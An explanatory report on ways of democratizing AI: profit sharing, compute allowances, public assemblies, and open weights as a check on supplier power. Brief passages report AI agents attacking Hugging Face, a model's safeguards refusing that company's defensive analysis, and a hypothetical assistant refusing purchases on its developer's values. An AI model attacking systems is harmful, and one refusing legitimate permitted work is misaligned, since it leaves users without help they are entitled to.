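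The effect of an AI allowance depends on what people may do with it. If they have to spend it themselves, it widens use of AI, much like a subsidised chatbot subscription. It would help a student who needs a tutor but not someone who needs to pay the rent.

A compute allowance also shares profits if people can sell it, but the amount they get depends on the price of compute. If that price fell by 80% in a year, an allowance worth $1,000 would be worth $200 a year later unless the provider increased it. Shares in an AI company would not necessarily lose value in the same way. Many poorer people would probably sell their allowance to companies that can make more money from it, so the use of compute could end up as concentrated as before.

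Pooling compute allowances may let more people develop AI. Suppose everyone received one hour a month on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A million speakers of a neglected language could together obtain 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month at full efficiency, enough to train a useful model. About 18 million people would have to pool a month's allowance to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. But a slice of GPT-7 wouldn't give people the connected chips they need for training if it only entitled them to answers from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

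Resale and pooling would make misuse harder to control. A criminal group could buy allowances from thousands of strangers, so the provider would have to check buyers as well as the original recipients. The provider would still control the data centres, and could change which models or how much work the allowance covers.

### Sharing profits between countries

OpenAI's wealth fund and Sanders's bill would both pay Americans. People in poorer countries may also lose work to AI, but their governments may have no leading AI company to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues consider international distribution a main advantage of the Windfall Clause over national taxes, though they leave open whether countries should get equal shares, shares based on population, or larger shares if they are poorer.

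Governments could also tax what foreign AI companies earn from local customers, but companies may report those profits in other countries. The International Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) finds that tax havens capture a significant share of the windfall profits in oil and mining during commodity booms. The problem could be worse in AI because a company can assign ownership of a model to a subsidiary in another country, while a mine can't be moved. The Windfall Clause could avoid this problem by counting the profits of all a company's subsidiaries, wherever they earn them.

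### Money without dangerous capability or control

Paying people a dividend from AI profits could spread money without giving anyone new access to a dangerous model. Alaska has similarly paid its residents annual dividends of $1,000 to $2,000 from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware, without giving them drilling equipment or a vote on where oil companies drill.

Recipients could spend the money on AI. At the $5.97 an hour Westenberg reported, $1,000 would rent an H100 chip for nearly 170 hours, enough for some fine-tuning of an open-weight model. The effect on misuse is probably small, because many people who want to do this can already find $1,000. Payments to governments could matter more, because a government that received billions could spend them on surveillance or cyberattacks as well as vaccines.

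O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their Clause distributes the profits of AI but not control of it. If a company paid in shares, they would want those shares to carry no votes. Similarly, the US government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without getting seats on its board, as Thubron (2026) notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Sharing profits can still reduce the political power that comes with great wealth, but a company that keeps $2.15 trillion of its annual profits would have plenty of that power left.

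Sanders's fund would have votes, so it would transfer control as well as money. The commission could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. But the president would nominate the commission's members. A president with a compliant Senate could therefore gain influence over all the leading AI companies at once, which might replace one concentration risk with another.

### Could dependence on AI revenue weaken regulation?

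Critics cited by Thubron warn of a conflict of interest if a government both owns shares in AI companies and regulates them. If a regulator delayed a powerful model for safety tests and AI share prices fell by 10%, a government with a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4.3 billion. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's dividend would fall by about $100 a year. Politicians and voters would then have a financial reason to oppose the delay.

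Companies appear to value this kind of political protection. According to Ekonomist, OpenAI hopes its offer will help it overcome opposition in Washington over data centres, jobs and cybersecurity. O'Keefe and colleagues also give lower political risk as a reason for companies to sign the Windfall Clause, since people who expect to benefit may press governments not to interfere. But the same pressure could also stop governments from imposing rules that are needed.

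They also describe the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The case shows a company trying to buy goodwill, but it does not show that such payments soften regulation.

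States can become dependent on one industry for revenue. Oil, gas and minerals provide 60% of government revenue in Angola and 57% in Nigeria (International Tax Observatory, 2026). These figures don't show whether dependence made either government more lenient, and AI would have to grow enormously to provide a similar share of American government revenue. A government that wants revenue for decades also has a reason to prevent a disaster that could ruin the industry. The claim that AI revenue would weaken regulation is plausible but unproven.

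A fund's design could reduce the danger. OpenAI's proposed fund would also invest in companies outside the AI industry, so its returns would depend less on any one developer. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns at most 10% of any public company, according to TAG24. Neither measure would fully protect a fund from a pause across the AI industry.

### Would sharing the prize slow the race?

If winning brings less money, companies have less reason to take risks to win. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and skipping some safety tests would raise one company's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Skipping the tests would be worth $100 billion to that company. If the winner had to donate 10% of the prize, skipping them would still be worth $90 billion. The donation would change the decision only if the company expected skipping the tests to cost it between $90 billion and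 $100 billion, for example in lawsuits. If the winner had to donate half, skipping the tests would be worth only $50 billion, so more companies would run them.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the Clause wouldn't significantly reduce companies' incentives to innovate. If they are right, it wouldn't do much to slow a race either. They also worry that investors might prefer companies that haven't signed, which could help a less responsible developer win. One remedy they suggest is to pay the distributor in shares and let new investors collect their returns first.

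A compulsory transfer of shares has a different effect from a donation of profits. Under Sanders's bill, the remaining shareholders would receive half of a company's gains and bear half of its losses. In the example, skipping the tests would be worth half as much to them and any lawsuits would cost them half as much, so the balance would stay the same. If the bill slowed the race, it would probably do so through the commission's votes.

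A shorter version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that sharing profits internationally might also reduce competition between countries. A country that expects a share of a foreign company's profits has less to fear economically from coming second. But governments also want AI for military power, which sharing profits doesn't distribute. All these claims about racing rest on reasoning about incentives. No company has yet earned profits equal to 1% of gross world product, so nobody has seen how one would behave under the Clause's higher rates.

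## What would a public say in AI governance look like, and would it make AI safer?

A public say in AI governance could range from a consultation a company can ignore to a law it must obey. It can make decisions about AI more legitimate, because the people affected have helped make them. Whether it also makes AI safer depends on what participants know, what they decide, and whether anyone must carry out their decision. AI companies have mostly asked the public for advice, so there is little evidence of what a public with authority over AI would do.

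### From advice to authority

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks public processes by how much power a company, government or other authority gives up. Its "Democracy Levels", modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, run from L0 to L5. The table below applies them to a company deciding when to publish a model's weights.

| Level | What the public process does | Example |
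|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | Executives decide whether to publish |
| L1 | Gives advice, when the company wants it and on a question the company chooses | An assembly recommends waiting, but executives may publish anyway |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | An assembly writes release rules, and the board can veto them only on published grounds |
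| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is lawful and feasible | The company has to follow the assembly's rules |
| L4 | Starts automatically under a set condition and makes a binding decision | A new assembly meets whenever a model passes a certain score on a cyberattack test |
| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place, within a system of checks and balances | Public bodies decide which releases need an assembly and how it should work |

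A company can operate at several levels at once. It might let an assembly write release rules subject to a veto (L2) while a regular public process makes binding rules for how its chatbot behaves (L4).

Consultations are at L1. Anyone may be able to respond, but Seger and colleagues point out that people who volunteer to take part have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else. Multistakeholder bodies, which bring together companies, academics and civil society groups, usually give advice too. One of them, the Partnership on AI, has organised non-binding agreements on generative AI among some of its members.

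A randomly selected assembly can claim more convincingly to represent the population, but its authority depends on what the organiser has promised. A company, for example, could treat its conclusions as advice or as binding. A binding vote, such as a referendum, is at L3, although voters usually choose between options written by others.

Ordinary legislation doesn't fit neatly on this scale, because a parliament doesn't need a company to agree to give up power. It can make rules for every company in the country, including those that would never hold an assembly. Seger and colleagues note that using existing institutions requires setting up little that is new, but that party politics can stall legislation and that it applies only within a country's borders.

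Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the levels could bind a company to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They would therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its power. They would also check whether the authority can legally bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it.

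### What companies and universities have tried

In 2023, Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI is a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, which the company's staff normally choose. For this project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated the principles. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed some of the wording, and trained a research model on the resulting list. It later used one of the clauses to train a model it released to customers.

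Ovadya and colleagues rate this as L1 because Anthropic decided how to edit the principles and which ones to use. The project could have reached L2 if the company had set out in advance its criteria for accepting or rejecting them, and L3 if it had committed to adopting whatever the public chose. The project shows that a company can turn public opinions into training material, but not whether the public's principles make a powerful model safer, since only one of them reached a released product.

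*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes Constitutional AI, a technique for getting a model to follow principles, from the question of who writes those principles. The technique works the same way whether philosophers, executives or the public wrote them, so a company can't make its models democratic just by adopting it.

OpenAI funded experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. Ovadya and colleagues count the programme among several early efforts that are imperfect but give companies useful experience. Grants can pay for better ways of consulting people, but they don't by themselves give anyone authority over OpenAI's models. To honour its 2026 principle that democratic processes should help make key decisions, OpenAI will have to say which results it would accept even if it disagreed with them.

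Meta has tried both representation and binding authority, but in separate bodies. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual social media posts, which Ovadya and colleagues rate as L4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only advise the company. Two of the people who wrote the framework worked at Meta when they published it.

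One of the more substantial recent processes was a citizens' assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. They surveyed 734 residents and brought together 40 randomly selected citizens, who agreed on 20 proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists the main themes as privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, and describes the assembly's report as a "compass" for policymakers and civil society. The universities couldn't put the proposals into effect, so the final decisions remained with governments and companies.

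Forty people can reflect a population's main differences but may miss small groups entirely. If organisers picked the forty at random, a group making up 2% of the population would have about a 45% chance of being left out (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups matter most.

Other processes have had even less authority. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event in spring 2026 with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, academia, civil society and the wider public. They made recommendations on AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. Despite the title, this was a stakeholder assembly, which many people attend because of their job or expertise.

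In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has twice recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that this was one of 85 recommendations in the committee's first interim report. The second report repeated it, according to Fine Gael's June press release *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Elected politicians, too, can evidently ask for public deliberation without being able to make it happen.

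### Objections to broader participation

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. It gives five objections: AI doesn't create a special need for democratic approval, and broader participation would duplicate existing institutions, take too many resources, create moral blind spots, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that concern its supporters.

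Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer several of these objections. They argue that people should have a say partly because giving them one treats them as equals, even when it doesn't improve the result. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who describes people as dominated when others set the conditions of their actions and they have no such influence in return.

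Wielinga and Buijsman report that Himmelreich would require democratic approval for something that is coercive or pervasively affects people's lives. But he argues that AI never has a pervasive effect by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has power. A welfare office, for instance, could cut off someone's benefits long before it bought software to detect fraud. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks have such wide influence only because of their algorithms. They also note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians, in which case voters may have approved the welfare office without approving how it now identifies suspects.

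Steingrüber and Baum add that whether an AI system is coercive depends on what alternatives people have. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. This is a minor inconvenience if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop, but it becomes coercive if everyone has to shop through that one assistant. The case for a public say is therefore stronger when a few companies dominate the market, and governments could weaken that case by ensuring that people can choose among differently designed systems.

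Himmelreich's second objection is that elected governments already regulate AI. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, doesn't settle whether companies may replace their translators with AI. This is true, but a parliament may leave a choice open on purpose because it thinks employers and workers should make it. Supporters of extra participation therefore need to explain why a particular gap is a problem. One reason, from Ovadya and colleagues, is that companies know more about their systems than legislators do and can act faster.

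The objection about resources is also about fairness. Himmelreich says the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. An open consultation could therefore give even more influence to people who already have it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help make decisions, which takes less work than helping to design a system.

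Paying 100 people $200 a day for five days would cost $100,000, plus staff, travel and experts. That is tiny next to the cost of developing a leading AI system. But payment doesn't remove every barrier. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that some people on unemployment benefits can't work and may also be unable to take part, so officials would have to find other ways to learn about their needs.

AI itself might reduce the cost of public deliberation by helping people find common ground or summarising thousands of opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports this idea but finds only that parts of such systems work in carefully designed settings. It also warns that AI can oversimplify people's preferences and give power to whoever controls the system. An AI company would have a conflict of interest if its own model summarised the public's complaints about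 the company.

Himmelreich's fourth objection is harder to answer. He thinks broad participation is "morally myopic", meaning that the public may overlook serious moral problems. An assembly might spend most of its time on fake images, which its members have seen, and hardly discuss whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Wielinga and Buijsman want organisers to give oppressed groups effective representation instead of relying on majority votes. This would help more with problems those groups know about than with unfamiliar dangers or harm to people in other countries, although expert briefings could partly make up for this.

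Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation doesn't fix injustices such as biased hiring software. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that effectively represented the people harmed by the software would probably help, but concede there may be better ways to improve results. A regulator that tested hiring software and fined companies for discrimination might remove more bias than an assembly would. Wielinga and Buijsman still see a reason for participation, because they also value being heard for its own sake.

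Wielinga and Buijsman support this with a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't make people consider the division fairer, but letting them try out and discuss other divisions did, even though 80% of the groups kept the original one. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may instead have seen for themselves that the algorithm had already found a good solution. Either way, a process can make a decision more acceptable without changing it.

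Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that they consider plausible-sounding misconceptions. They accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks and mainly warn against dismissing it too early. Their caution is reasonable for the objection about resources, since that objection is a good reason not to ask everyone to deliberate about everything but only a weak argument against holding a paid assembly on one important decision.

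Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of adding more participation. A regulator could, for example, publish its reasons for approving a model and answer questions from elected representatives. He doesn't want to leave AI to companies, so the disagreement is narrower than his title suggests. Outside scrutiny would matter under either approach. Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, emphasises the role of vigilant journalists, who could report when a company or regulator ignores public advice.

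### Who gets a say?

Anyone who organises a vote or an assembly has to decide who may take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The participants can't settle it democratically at the start, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on the question.

One common view is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For AI, this could include almost everyone in the world. If a company in California publishes a model's weights, a criminal in one country could use the model to attack a hospital in another. The hospital's patients can't vote in California, even though they have as much at stake as anyone there.

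A narrower answer is that only people who are forced to obey a decision should have a say in it. Someone whose government requires them to report their health through an AI system would have a say, but someone who freely chooses a chatbot would have no right to help run the company behind it, because they can stop using it. This rule keeps the group manageable but excludes the hospital patients, because nobody forced them to obey a decision.

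Other answers are based on how well the group would work. People with a shared identity may listen to one another more and put less weight on their own interests, which favours a national or local process. The argument for a wider process is that a more varied group may notice problems that a uniform one would miss.

Anthropic drew its participants from the United States, although people in many other countries use its models. If it had instead selected 1,000 people at random from the world's roughly 8 billion, Americans would have had about 40 seats, and a country of 1 million people would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of having any. Such an assembly would represent individuals equally, but many governments would probably reject a binding decision by a body that included none of their citizens.

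Ovadya and colleagues make the problem easier by limiting which decisions call for a public process. They think the case is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the effort. The safety standard that a highly capable model must meet before release satisfies all these conditions, unlike a chatbot's colour scheme, but it also affects the largest number of people. An algorithm that sets the pace of work in a warehouse is an easier case, since the workers are an obvious group with a strong claim to a say.

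No single definition of the public fits every decision. A practical compromise is to give binding authority to people subject to a rule and a formal hearing to others it affects. For example, a national parliament could invite evidence from foreign hospitals before making rules for open-weight models, though the hospitals would still depend on parliament's goodwill.

### Does governance come before the other three aims?

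Seger and colleagues claim that democratizing governance takes precedence over the other meanings. They argue that wider use, development or profit-sharing is valuable only when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. If those people would rather restrict a model, releasing it to everyone isn't democratic in the sense that gives the word its moral appeal.

This is persuasive as a rule for settling conflicts. If researchers want a model's weights and hospitals fear attacks, neither group can justify its preference just by calling it democratic. A fair public process gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, and the company that owns the model can't offer that reason.

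It is less persuasive as an account of why access is valuable. A patient who uses a translation app to understand her doctor benefits whether or not anyone voted to allow it. If a majority banned the app out of dislike for foreigners, it would be just as useful to her as before, and she would have good reason to call the ban unjust. Seger and colleagues could agree, since they list constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic methods. But they would then be accepting that the patient's interests matter regardless of how a majority votes.

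A public say in governance also depends on the other three aims. People who have never used an AI system will find it harder to judge one. An assembly that relies on a company's own tests can't check them unless independent researchers have access to the model. Poorer residents may be unable to take part if they can't afford to miss work.

A democratic process is supposed to produce rules that everyone has reason to accept, even when people disagree deeply about values. Steingrüber and Baum argue that someone could also reasonably reject the rules of the process itself, such as equal votes. They don't think this refutes democratic approaches, but they argue that supporters have to justify the procedure before using it to justify anything else.

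Even supporters of public control want it to have limits. Ovadya and colleagues agree with the libertarian view that individuals should ideally make most choices about their own use of AI, but would use public processes to address wider social effects and harm to third parties. On this view, governance has priority when one person's access puts others at risk, while choices such as using a chatbot to plan a holiday are left to the individual.

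### Legitimate decisions can still be reckless

A legitimate decision about AI can still be unsafe, because legitimacy depends on how people make the decision and safety depends on its consequences. A country could vote in a fair and well-informed referendum to publish the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, and the release could cause an epidemic. A company could prevent that epidemic by secretly cancelling the release, even though nobody had authorised it to decide for everyone.

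One reason to expect good decisions from a large group is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose *n* people, where *n* is odd, choose between a right and a wrong option. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and they judge independently. The chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

Here *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. A majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Under the theorem, large groups have an advantage only when their members do better than chance.

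Steingrüber and Baum point out that people rarely meet the theorem's conditions, though theorists have found weaker versions. Assembly members hear the same experts and talk to one another, so their errors aren't independent. If a misleading briefing caused them all to vote the same way, 101 people would be no more reliable than one. The theorem also applies to groups of experts. If three independent experts were each right 90% of the time, their majority would be right about 97% of the time, nearly as often as the 101 citizens.

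The theorem also assumes there is a right answer. This makes sense for a factual question, such as whether a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, but is more doubtful for a question of values, such as how much extra risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public input, at least for some applications. For a model release, experts could estimate the danger, and an assembly or parliament could decide how much to accept.

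A better reason to think that a public say could make AI safer is that the public bears harm that companies don't have to pay for. Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a release that would cause $20 billion in expected harm, of which it would have to pay $1 billion. The company would gain $9 billion by going ahead. If the public would receive $5 billion in benefits and bear the other $19 billion in harm, a well-informed public would vote against the release.

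By the same reasoning, wider participation makes a decision safer only if the participants bear the risk or care about those who do. If most of the $19 billion in harm fell on people in other countries, voters at home could gain from the release and approve it. Voters might also take large risks if they believed a rival country would otherwise get ahead.

A slow public process could also give attackers time to catch up. It might take six months to decide whether to release a closed model that defenders could use to find security flaws. Open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so attackers might have an equivalent by the time defenders got the model. Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be slow but think better methods could speed them up. An L4 process could help, because organisers would recruit participants and agree on the rules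 before anyone needed a decision.

### When the public prefers restrictions

A democratic public may choose to restrict AI. Seger and colleagues compare such restrictions with treaty limits on nuclear weapons and rules for laboratories that handle hazardous material.

The Swiss assembly gives some idea of what people may ask for after deliberation. Its emphasis on privacy, transparency and human control implies limits on how companies and public bodies use AI. People can want such limits without wanting less access or slower progress. For example, someone could want a chatbot to be cheap and widely available and also want its provider to delete their conversations.

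Opinion polls reach more people than assemblies but give them less chance to think. A simple random sample of 734 people would give a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance differences between samples, not the effect of question wording. The same person could sincerely answer yes to "Should companies slow down AI development until it is safer?", which mentions only a benefit of slowing down, and no to "Should your country slow down AI development if its rivals do not?", which mentions only a cost. Majority support for "slowing AI" is therefore weak evidence of which restrictions people would accept.

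Restrictions can be unfair to minorities even if the majority has good reasons for them. Suppose voters ban all open-weight models above a certain capability because they fear cyberattacks. Speakers of a language that no large company serves might lose their best chance of building a good model, while most voters would lose nothing they use. An exemption for supervised research, or permission to adapt a hosted model, could reduce this loss without giving attackers the weights.

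Restrictions can also be temporary. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an authority could make a decision binding for two years, or until a model passes a particular test. If a two-year ban turned out to be unnecessary, the public could let it lapse.

### Public decisions about compute

*AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that democratic control of large AI systems is hardly possible, because designing and producing them takes such a large technical and organisational effort. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can run. This is a good argument against expecting self-organised communities to train frontier models, but a weaker one against democratic governance, since a parliament can decide whether to allow nuclear power stations, and on what conditions, without running one. The large amounts of compute that frontier models need may even help regulators, because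 data centres are easier to find than copies of a program.

The most local of these decisions is whether to permit a data centre. Residents near a proposed site have to live with the building and its demand for electricity, while most of the people who use its AI live elsewhere. A local vote is therefore a good way to decide about noise or land, but a poor way to manage AI risk, because a company refused by one town may build in another and train the same model there. A national government could attach safety conditions to every permit, though companies might then build abroad.

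Bans on chip exports make the boundary problem more acute. A ban binds a country's own chipmakers, but it also affects researchers abroad who can't vote in that country. Those researchers would have a say if everyone affected by the ban had one, but not if only those subject to it did. The same is true of people in a third country who would be safer if the chips never reached a hostile army.

A public could also decide who gets to use compute it has paid for and how much to reserve for independent safety tests. The people who pay are easier to identify in this case, although the results may affect many others.

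Rules for training could affect risk more directly. Suppose a parliament required developers to get approval before using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. By Epoch AI's estimates, this rule would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 within six months.

A fixed FLOP threshold would soon miss models that voters had meant to control. Parliament could instead set the level of danger that requires approval and have a regulator regularly update the threshold and add capability tests. Elected representatives would need access to the regulator's evidence, because a technical change to the threshold could exempt a dangerous model without any public decision to accept the risk.

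## Does wider access to AI reduce the power of those who control it?

Wider access to AI reduces a supplier's power only if users could manage without that supplier. People who can switch to a comparable model, or run one privately, have some protection if a company raises its prices or closes their account. Without that option, using the company's AI more may make them more dependent on it. Open-weight models give people an alternative to the leading companies, but the most capable ones need hardware that few people own.

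### From having AI to controlling it

The argument that access prevents domination has four steps:

1. AI gives power to whoever has it.
2. If only a few people have AI, they can dominate everyone else.
3. If everyone has AI, nobody can dominate.
4. Spreading access to AI therefore prevents domination.

The third step relies on the unstated premise that having a tool gives people control over those who supply it. This is false for most tools. A household with electricity can do far more than one without, but it can't set the power company's prices or stop the company from disconnecting it.

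The power to do things with AI is different from power over its suppliers, meaning influence over what they build, charge and allow. A newspaper can use a hosted model to search 100,000 leaked documents that its reporters would never have time to read. But if the documents are about the company that runs the model, the company could close the newspaper's account.

Wider access to AI might prevent domination if it made everyone roughly equal. Rough equality is plausible among users. If small firms can afford legal analysis that only large firms could buy before, the large firms lose an advantage. Equality between users and suppliers is less plausible. Suppose an AI company runs a million agents on its own chips and a newspaper runs 100. If falling costs let both run ten times as many, the company still has 10,000 agents for each of the newspaper's. It may also have a better model that it hasn't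 released.

A rough measure of a supplier's power over one user is how much the user would lose by leaving:

supplier's hold ≈ value of its service − value of the best alternative

Suppose a clinic gains $10,000 a year from a hosted model and would gain $7,000 from the best alternative, after paying for the service in each case. The supplier's hold on the clinic is the $3,000 difference, because the supplier could raise its price by almost that much before the clinic had a financial reason to leave. If a new competitor raises the value of the alternative to $9,000, the hold falls to $1,000, even if the clinic never switches. But if there is no competitor and the clinic has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, the alternative might be worth only $2,000. The hold would then be $8,000, so using more AI would have given the supplier more power.

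### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Politicians and companies argued about this in the United States in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed the leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance, but it was close enough to alarm American companies and officials. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost.

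The US government considered responding with sanctions. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property. The dispute was partly about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models, but a company can also use the method to copy the abilities of a competitor's model without permission.

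On 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, expand access to compute for startups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also wanted the government to address unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation in general.

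More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August. They included the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and developers of open models such as Meta and Mistral. OpenAI signed within days of the letter's publication. Signing didn't commit any of them to publish a model's weights.

The signatories make a version of the argument that wider access spreads power. They say that open weights strengthen competition, which keeps AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands". They also say that open weights give customers more control, because organisations can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and choose where to run it. That control applies to an organisation's own copy of a model, and the signatories don't propose giving the public a say in what developers build. They expect competition to spread the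 gains without any tax or fund.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained the decision in a 27 July post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

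On safety, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have, and that more people examining a model will lead to better safeguards. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

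Amodei didn't think stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

These measures would affect concentration in different ways. Safety tests could block a dangerous model without removing harmless alternatives to the leading companies' models. Chip controls and action against distillation could weaken an authoritarian government, but they could also weaken the Chinese developers whose models compete with those of American suppliers. Someone who fears a dominant Chinese state more than a dominant American company might accept this, but a clinic in Kenya that wants several suppliers has less reason to.

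Both sides had commercial interests. AI Central's newsletter article *Cui Bono* points out that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic's investment in its models, while companies that sell infrastructure gain when more organisations run models independently. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are true.

### The case for open weights as a check on power

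Open weights give customers an alternative if their supplier raises its prices. This helps even customers who never download a model, because the threat of leaving can limit the price, as it did in the clinic example. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models.

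Open weights also protect users from losing access. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A French hospital that relied on one of these models could have lost access through a decision that neither it nor Anthropic made. The US government could not have remotely switched off an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers.

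A supplier can also block a user by mistake. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Formosa Deportiva, Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said this failed because the model's safeguards could not identify the company's requests as defensive. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 and quickly contained the attack. This is a single case, and Hugging Face has far more expertise than most victims. But it shows that a less capable alternative can be worth having when a better model refuses a user's requests.

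### The hardware behind free weights

Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves. The programmer Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that its weights are a 1.56-terabyte download. Just holding them in memory would take 20 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to running Kimi K3 than computation. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it is divided into many parts that each handle only some of the tokens. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4%, for each token. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, but the next token may need different ones, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory.

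For efficiency, Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked AI chips. At the $5.97 an hour that Westenberg reported for an H100, 64 chips would cost about $3.3 million a year. Moonshot also sells hosted access at $15 per million tokens of output. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, $3.3 million would buy about 600,000 answers of 1,000 tokens every day for a year. A national health service might need that many, but a village clinic would save a great deal by using hosted access. An organisation with few users could run the model on fewer chips, though probably still at a cost no household would pay.

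The licence that Moonshot AI published with Kimi K3's weights limits who can offer this service. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have made more than $20 million in any 12 months. Internal use is exempt, so a large hospital can run the model for its own staff without asking, but the big hosting companies that could serve small clinics cheaply need Moonshot's permission.

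Moonshot has tightened its terms. Willison notes that for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the company required only that the largest businesses display the model's name. Moonshot could publish its next model on stricter terms or keep it closed. Users would still have Kimi K3, but it would become a weaker alternative as closed models improved.

### Who gains when models are free?

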